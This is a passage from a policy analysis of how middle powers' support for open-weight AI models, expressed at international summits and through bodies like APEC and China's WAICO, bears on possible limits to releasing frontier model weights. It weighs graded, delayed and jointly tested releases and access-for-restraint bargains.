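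The European Commission showed drafts of the statement to EU member states on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). Austria sent comments, as a register of the Austrian Parliament (2025) shows. The phrase on open models already appears in the draft of 30 January, which Transformer obtained, and is the same in the version of 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Between those two versions, the negotiators limited the statement to civil uses of AI and added a sentence about mapping existing AI governance, but they didn't change the passages on openness or safety.

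So the last round of comments had no visible effect on open models. It is not known who first proposed the phrase, though it fits France's plans from November. The evidence about the missing thresholds is better. Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, whom Macron had appointed to prepare the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them.

India co-chaired the summit, and an Indian and a French official led its working group on governance. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group brought together 29 states, along with companies, international organisations and civil society groups, and met for seven months to seek consensus. Its subjects included safety frameworks. The late addition about mapping AI governance seems to refer to this work.

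A charter from the same week is better evidence of what individual governments wanted than the summit's main statement. Ten countries, including France, Germany, India, Nigeria and Switzerland, endorsed the charter on AI in the public interest, which promised a "resilient ecosystem" for open models and standards, according to MLex's *Paris charter on public-interest AI, open models endorsed by ten nations* (2025). They gave themselves until the end of June 2025 to identify what each would contribute. Most governments at the summit signed the main statement but not the charter, so endorsing it was a deliberate choice. It was also an easy choice, because the charter put no limits on what they could do at home.

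The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the main statement, for different reasons. VOV World's *US, UK refuse to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance called for international rules that encourage AI instead of strangling it. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that a British spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and dealt too little with national security. Neither government gave the phrase on open models as its reason. Britain's refusal to sign therefore can't be counted as opposition to open weights, and France's signature is little indication of whether it would accept limits on the most dangerous models.

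### India and the New Delhi declaration

A year later, India got the United States and the United Kingdom to join the New Delhi Declaration. Its publication was delayed while Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, tried to raise the number of signatories from just over 70 to more than 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). He secured 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026). Nigeria, which had endorsed the Paris charter, isn't among the 91.

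The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) has one sentence on open source, which credits "Open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" with helping AI systems spread across sectors. This wording is weaker than the Paris wording because "where appropriate" lets every government decide for itself, and because the sentence is about applications, not models. A developer can publish all the code of an application that depends on a closed model. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks, but didn't mention severe risks.

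Narendra Modi went much further in his speech. ThePrint's *PM Modi pitches for democratisation of AI* (2026) reports him as saying that some countries think AI should be developed confidentially, while India thinks it will serve the world only if it is shared. Another translation, in B360 Nepal's *India's Modi says AI must be accessible and inclusive* (2026), has him saying that AI would be beneficial only when "its core systems are open".

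This matches Indian policy at home. *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Mittal, 2026) describes three decades of official preference for open-source software, especially in procurement. India restricted DeepSeek's online services, but mainly because they stored data in China. In private, Mittal writes, Indian policymakers treated DeepSeek's release as a technical asset and as evidence that a country could build its own AI with limited resources.

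The evidence doesn't show that other governments weakened India's text. The revised draft of 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), has exactly the same sentence on open source as the final version, so the search for signatories after the summit didn't change it. No earlier draft seems to be public. Washington may have asked for "where appropriate", or India may have included it from the start to attract as many countries as possible.

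Mittal sees the declaration as a step beyond Paris because it focuses on access and inclusion and implicitly treats openness as a matter of degree. She thinks openness attracted so many delegations because they wanted it for different purposes. Some hoped it would spread AI in poorer countries, some saw it as a way for middle powers to catch up with the United States and China by building on other people's work, and others had common technical standards in mind. A text that satisfied all three groups would have been hard to make precise about weights.

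Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, are less impressed by the declaration. They point out that it contains no concrete commitment to open-source AI, whereas recent US trade agreements with India and Indonesia oblige the parties to protect trade secrets and let data flow freely. These governments have therefore accepted binding terms on trade secrets, whose protection mainly benefits companies that keep their models closed.

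The American endorsement may also mean less than it seems. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation but still opposes formal global governance of AI. At the summit, American officials promoted exports of American chips, cloud services and models as the way for partners to build "sovereign" AI.

### The G7, APEC and the United Nations

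The G7's Hiroshima process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code calls for risk assessments before deployment and lists model weights among the things developers may need to secure, but it doesn't specify when they may publish those weights. The G7's 2026 text on openness covers how to label models accurately and also imposes no duty on anyone who releases one.

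The statement from Chengdu on 23 July 2026 has slightly more to do with model release. China chaired this meeting of digital ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC), whose members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Indonesia. In the statement (APEC, 2026), the ministers encouraged each other to support open-source models and projects whose makers provide "strong security assurance" while developing and deploying them. They added that this support should respect security, data protection and intellectual property.

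The ministers didn't define "strong security assurance". A developer can test an open-weight model thoroughly before release, but it can't assure the security of copies that other people deploy. A government could read the sentence strictly to justify supporting only models that somebody supervises in use, or loosely to justify supporting almost any open model whose developer had run some tests. Either way, the sentence is a recommendation, and the ministers acknowledged that members have different AI policies.

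All parties agreed to the statement, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). The US government therefore endorsed support for open-source models while it was considering a ban on Chinese ones. On the same day, its testers and Britain's published their findings on Kimi K3's hacking ability. The security condition may have made the text easier for Washington to accept, but no drafts are public, and the final wording doesn't show what the United States, China or any middle power asked for. APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), from a second meeting in Chengdu the next day, repeats the sentence almost word for word.

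The UN General Assembly put open AI models on the agenda of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with the development of safe AI. The dialogue is a forum for discussion and can't impose duties on developers.

### China's offer

China has made open models part of a larger offer to other governments. In July 2025, its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that would offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. The proposal didn't win formal approval that year.

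On 16 July 2026, a month after the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference there the next day. He urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and promised to help developing countries build AI capacity, Ferrari reports. In a clear reference to the United States, he also said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

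Zweifel-Keegan suggests that China's shortage of computing power is one motive for the offer, because countries that run open weights pay for the computing themselves. He questions how much autonomy these countries will gain if they end up with Chinese hardware and standards.

Brazil and Indonesia are the most important middle powers known to have joined the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), as well as Belarus, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026).

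Wealthy American allies are largely missing from the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) lists six founders by name, including Russia and Brazil, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries. These make up 28 of the 29, so at most one of France, Germany, Britain, Canada and Australia could have signed, and no published account names any of them as a signatory.

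None of these governments seems to have explained publicly why it stayed out. Distrust of China, fear of annoying Washington and caution about a new body with few known rules are all plausible reasons. Not signing also doesn't amount to refusing to talk. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to the conference.

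Membership doesn't appear to commit anyone to open weights. The foreign ministry lists the organisation's aims as cooperation, global governance and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and mentions no rule on publishing or withholding models. Brazil signed although its own SoberanIA was closed at launch. Indonesia is dealing with both sides, as its Sahabat-AI builds on Meta's Llama and it has a trade agreement with the United States. India has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on chips and critical minerals.

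Xi's speech also did not bind Chinese companies. Days later, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but it launched the next one, Qwen4-Max, only as a service. Beijing has since proposed export controls that could one day limit open releases too.

### Whether openness displaced severe risks

Although open models entered the Paris statement just as the promised thresholds disappeared, they may not have displaced the thresholds, which the organisers had other reasons to drop. They had widened the agenda to jobs, culture and energy, and Bouverot didn't take catastrophic risks seriously, so she could have left the thresholds out even if she had no interest in open models. The public drafts also show no trade between the two subjects, since both passages stayed the same.

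New Delhi is a better test of whether praise for openness had been crowding out mention of severe risks, because the signatories there weakened the wording on open source. Mention of severe risks still didn't return. Three months later, the G7 ministers praised openness and raised dual-use concerns in the same text, so governments can evidently agree on both.

Summit language on open models and on severe risks seems to have changed mostly independently after 2025, when the summits turned towards growth and adoption and a new American administration rejected anything resembling global regulation. That shift probably helped put open models on the agenda and push severe risks off it. However, four summits with different hosts are too few to rule out that language on open models displaced some of the language on severe risks. Governments that promote open models have a reason to avoid thresholds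 for frontier models, which would have covered open weights too, though no public draft shows a government doing so.

The declarations a government signs are a poor guide to what it would accept. France and India both signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned about misuse and loss of control, and then left such warnings out of the texts of the summits they hosted. Officials continued to discuss the risks elsewhere. Mittal reports that misuse of open models remained a major concern in New Delhi's public sessions, and that participants wanted shared open-source tools for testing models.

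Switzerland, which paid for Apertus and endorsed the Paris charter, will host the next summit in 2027. Mittal expects the country to promote open models as shared infrastructure. If the summit's text also revived the thresholds promised in Seoul, that would be strong evidence that support for openness doesn't prevent agreement on severe risks.

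## Whether this support weakens control over frontier releases

No international agreement limits the publication of frontier weights, so middle powers can't have undermined one yet. But their support for openness could make a future limit harder to agree or easier to get round. The effect of that support would depend on what the limit needed in order to work.

### The participation problem

A release restriction works only if every developer able to build a comparable model takes part. Otherwise it holds back a dangerous ability only until the first developer outside the restriction publishes a model that has it:

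delay gained = earliest release by a developer outside the restriction − earliest release if there were no restriction.

Suppose a closed model shows a new hacking ability in month 0. Company A would publish weights with the same ability in month 6, company B in month 9, company C in month 14, and a public laboratory in a middle power in month 31.

| Developers under the restriction | First public release | Delay gained |
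|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | – |
| B | Month 6 | None |
| A | Month 9 | 3 months |
| A and B | Month 14 | 8 months |
| A, B and C | Month 31 | 25 months |

Binding only A delays the release by three months, while binding only B does not delay it. The middle-power laboratory makes no difference until A, B and C have all joined, but after that it alone determines the release date.

Month 31 is a rough estimate for a laboratory that can afford a training run like that of Switzerland's Apertus, which took 6.74 × 10^24 operations. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance every eight months, a run of that size would match a model trained with 10^26 operations after

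8 × log₂(10^26 ÷ 6.74 × 10^24) ≈ 31 months.

A laboratory that could afford twice the computation would get there eight months sooner.

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety tests, in which it trained the model to do harmful tasks. The company decided that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Keeping gpt-oss closed would therefore have delayed access to a model like it by only a few weeks.

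Companies can make the same argument against any limit that applies only to them. The American companies that wrote to policymakers in July 2026 warned that restrictions could drive users to Chinese systems, according to Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026).

### How middle powers could weaken a limit

The argument that middle powers' support for openness does harm is strongest if the United States and China come to want a limit on frontier releases. They would then need other governments to help enforce it, and those that had spent years funding and praising open models might refuse. Middle powers could also influence what the two producer countries decide in the first place.

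There is little sign so far that middle-power governments have protected a frontier release by voting for weak international texts or exempting open models from their own laws. The summit declarations since Paris contain no thresholds for withholding weights, but no public draft shows a middle power removing one to protect open models. The best-known exemption for open models, the EU's, doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

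Foreign demand can also reward companies for publishing their models' weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen. Both models must have been in preparation before the cut-off, so they are better evidence of existing demand than of a reaction to it. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating Huawei's strategy in telecoms by giving away the weights and selling the technology around them. A ministry that buys that technology makes publishing the weights more profitable.

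However, middle-power governments are probably a small part of this demand. In an interview that Cheung and Wang quote, a Z.ai manager explains that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after DeepSeek's R1 showed how famous an open model could make a company. The foreign market he mentioned was the United States. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max even though several governments build on Qwen.

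A country that produces AI models and refuses limits on releasing them can also claim to be serving other countries. When China's commerce ministry explained its draft export controls in October 2026, its spokesperson said that China supported AI development in the global South. Xie and Huang report that the ministry promised extra help with technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization if the exports were for training, sharing technology or writing rules. Brazil's and Indonesia's membership makes China's claim more credible. But this kind of legitimacy is most useful to a government under pressure to restrict its companies, and no coalition is currently pressing China to do so.

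Servers in a middle power could keep offering a model after the United States or China ordered its removal. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights to strong encryption, which the United States treated as a munition in the 1990s. Knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the United States had dropped most of its controls by 2000. But a middle power's copy would help criminals only if it were public and few others existed. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". There seems to have been no order to remove a frontier model, so no middle power has had one to defy by hosting the model publicly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

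Finally, a middle power could publish a dangerous model of its own. Woodward and Rogoyski find that the United States and China produce all fifty top-ranked foundation models, and that no other state is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. They add that a determined state "can always build last year's model". South Korea's planned frontier programme and Britain's Lumen aim to build more advanced models than that. If one of them succeeded and its owners published the weights, a release limit that covered only American and Chinese companies would no longer work for models of that ability.

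### The case that Washington and Beijing decide

The opposing view is that middle powers can't weaken control over frontier releases because they have no frontier developers to control. The US and Chinese governments make the decisions, and both have begun to restrict models for their own reasons.

The most important exemption for open weights so far came from Washington. In August 2026 the White House showed companies a framework for testing frontier models before release, and it excluded American open-weight models, according to Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026). Xinhua reports that the review is voluntary and covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though open models might face it later if their abilities jump. The Biden administration's export rule on weights had also excluded open models, a choice Just Security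 connects with the backlash against California's Senate Bill 1047, which concerned the safety of large models. American companies lobbied hard for open weights less than two weeks before the August decision, but no middle-power government is known to have done so.

Washington has been stricter with Chinese models, but less strict than many people expected. In July, Uren thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign organisations. By mid-October it had not listed any of them on the grounds of their open models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhou describes a mixture of bans on government purchases, technical defences against companies that train on American models' output, and support for American open models.

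China's debate is also mainly about Chinese interests. Cheung and Wang describe the scholar Huang Li's proposal for a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon. At meetings with the largest AI companies, officials raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence.

Chinese practice remains permissive, however. Six days after the October draft, a social media account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account also said that companies could continue selling their products "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became public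 while the rules were pending (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*). Webster thinks Beijing hasn't settled how to balance openness and control (2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Xi's July speech praised open source but also called for security and control.

The evidence supports the claim that the United States and China decide whether frontier models are released openly, but not the stronger claim that they are already preventing open releases. Neither government is known to have stopped a company from publishing a frontier model's weights. The two can also make narrow agreements without other countries. AsiaOne reports that they have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and their dialogue on advanced AI is bilateral.

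Open models may even help with control, because they let outsiders test and study AI. An institute in a country without access to Anthropic's Mythos can still examine Kimi K3's weights and test how easily retraining removes its safeguards. Restricting only the most capable open models would still allow most of this research, since researchers can study many kinds of failure in weaker models, but they would have more trouble studying the abilities that worry governments most.

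### Leicht's critique

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that trying to influence American and Chinese developers from within middle powers was always a flawed plan and is now untenable. The plan relies on a large market's rules changing how developers build their models for everyone.

Leicht thinks this works best the first time, when officials can negotiate the details without much political attention. AI now gets a lot of it, and the US government watches for foreign rules that bind American companies. A developer that finds a European duty too burdensome can ask Washington for help. He is equally sceptical about the call for international "red lines" at the United Nations, which cannot act on an issue if a major power objects.

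He also thinks these attempts backfire. American opponents of AI safety rules can dismiss them as European imports. Advocates in middle powers also lose influence at home if they seem to put a global mission above the national interest. He would rather these advocates helped their governments defend against misuse and cope with AI's economic effects.

If Leicht is right, a middle power gives up little control by supporting open weights, because opposing them would have achieved little. But spoiling an agreement takes less power than imposing one. A government that can't stop Moonshot AI from publishing a model could still host the files, or fund the laboratory that publishes in month 31. Leicht also accepts that middle powers have some influence. He considers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice an effective tool, although he doubts it adds much to Californian law. He also says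 countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have "real leverage" over AI development, though using it would be economically suicidal.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht compares AI with the naval arms race after the First World War. Britain and the United States signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, after four years of racing, only once Britain could no longer afford to continue and the United States had little need for more ships. Chatham House similarly suggests that lasting AI rules may emerge only from a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. If so, a middle power's summit speeches today may matter less than whether it would quickly join an agreement on limits after a disaster. The naval treaty also bound Japan, France and Italy, so Britain and the United States were not restraining only themselves.

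### Graded, delayed and jointly tested releases

Some proposals would keep most models free to download and restrict only the dangerous ones. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. For frontier models above a risk threshold, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as they apply for access to medical data from the UK Biobank. Other people could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

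Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests. They could build on the "safety case", which combines a precise claim that a model is safe, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. Experts on subjects such as chemical weapons would help decide which abilities matter.

Graded release could suit a middle power that wants protection against losing access to models. If governments as well as researchers could apply for approval, a ministry could keep a working copy of a model that the public couldn't download. But the country would gain little if the US or Chinese government decided whom to approve.

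Each approved copy is also a security risk, because one leak turns a restricted release into a public one. If 50 institutions hold copies and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. These numbers are made up, but they show why a tier for approved users would have to stay small or very secure.

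The proposal doesn't solve the participation problem either. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Anthropic had flagged a potentially high risk that its closed model Claude Opus 4 could help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an R1 model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose, because general benchmarks don't measure that risk, but it shows how a company can publish what a competitor would withhold. The tiers under discussion in China wouldn't necessarily fix this, because they would sort models by their importance to Chinese national security. Beijing might keep a model at home because it was valuable, even if it posed little danger to anyone else.

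A delayed release would give defenders time without withholding a model permanently. If every company waited six extra months before publishing, A's release in the example would move from month 6 to month 12. If only A waited, B would still publish in month 9, so A's wait would gain defenders only three months. A delay is more useful in cyber security than in biology, where defences take much longer to prepare. A six-month delay would also make fallbacks worse, because a government whose best open model is eight months behind the frontier would then have one that is 14 months behind.

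Middle powers could start shared testing soonest, because many already have testing bodies. Schwab and colleagues think these states can't individually write treaties that bind frontier laboratories but can set up the practical arrangements to support such treaties. Özcan and colleagues suggest the international network of safety institutes could agree on common tests. The institutes have different priorities. Singapore's seems to focus on applications and Britain's on frontier models.

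Shared tests would give governments the same facts and make it harder for a company to choose a lenient evaluator, but they would not stop a company from publishing a model that failed. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. Tech Policy Press therefore argues that mandatory reviews need to come with a ban on dangerous models that fail them.

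### Access in return for restraint

The United States could also promise middle powers lasting access to its best closed models if they supported limits on open ones. Experts discussed a broader version of this bargain at a workshop on 17 June 2026, five days after the order against Anthropic. Carnegie Endowment and Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarises that version as assured access in exchange for safety and security commitments. This would address a main reason for wanting open weights, because a government that could rely on access to Claude would have less need of a fallback.

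The trouble is that a country which helps to restrict open models also weakens its own insurance. Let q be the chance that Washington keeps its promise, A the country's gain if it does, and L the country's loss if Washington breaks the promise and no good open model is available. The bargain pays on average if

q × A > (1 − q) × L.

If the loss is three times the gain, q has to be above 75 per cent. The June order makes that much confidence hard to justify. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates had accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for access. Its users still lost Fable for 19 days, like everyone else.

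The Carnegie Endowment and Stanford describe three obstacles. Many countries don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Some have little leverage to make it keep its promises, because they lack anything it badly wants, such as the data India has or the energy Brazil has. Others worry more about jobs and dependence on foreign companies than about catastrophic risks, so they would see safety commitments mainly as a concession. Their view could change if a widely available model caused serious harm across borders.

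Even countries with something to offer may get only one chance to threaten to withhold it, because suppliers will then look elsewhere. The US government may not want the bargain either, since it exempts American open models from its own review and supports their development.

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States, even as an ally, could deny it GPS in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a friendly government's assurances are never fully credible. They think the problem may be worse for AI, because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

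In 2004, however, Europe agreed to change a planned Galileo signal so that American forces could jam it without disrupting their own military signal. It made this concession while building an alternative to GPS, whereas under the AI bargain, countries would be asked to weaken their alternative first.

Nuclear fuel is a closer comparison, because the supplier offered access in return for restraint. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur power station with enriched uranium for 30 years. India accepted inspections there and agreed to use only American fuel. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed a law that required customers to accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. India refused, American deliveries ended, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. The two governments could dispute whether India had betrayed the purpose of the agreement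 or the United States had changed its terms. An AI bargain could end in the same dispute unless it defined in advance what would count as a breach.

The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for eligible members that lose their normal supply. An AI equivalent might keep a closed model's weights in a secure data centre under international control and let members use the model if its supplier cut them off. This would make a promise of continued access more credible without publishing the weights. But a thief could copy the weights, which is impossible with uranium, and the stored model would need regular replacement.

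### Evidence that would separate the two cases

Events so far fit both cases, because companies still publish strong models and no government has agreed a limit that middle powers could undermine. Future events could show which case is right.

| Event | Evidence that middle powers weaken control | Evidence that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China agree to limit frontier releases | Middle powers refuse to join, or host the files | Middle powers join and enforce the limit |
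| Negotiators discuss thresholds for withholding weights | Drafts show middle powers removing thresholds that both producers accept | Drafts show Washington or Beijing removing them |
| Beijing considers blocking an open release | It relents after requests from partner governments | It blocks the release despite their requests |
| A middle power trains a near-frontier model | The developer publishes the weights despite failed safety tests | The developer withholds them |

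The strongest evidence would come if Washington and Beijing agreed to restrict frontier releases, because middle powers would then have an agreement they could undermine. The terms of South Korea's frontier programme may provide weaker evidence sooner. If the government requires firms to publish their weights regardless of safety test results, it will be preparing to become the developer outside the restriction. If it allows those results to delay or prevent publication, it will show that a government can support open models and still accept a limit on the most dangerous ones.
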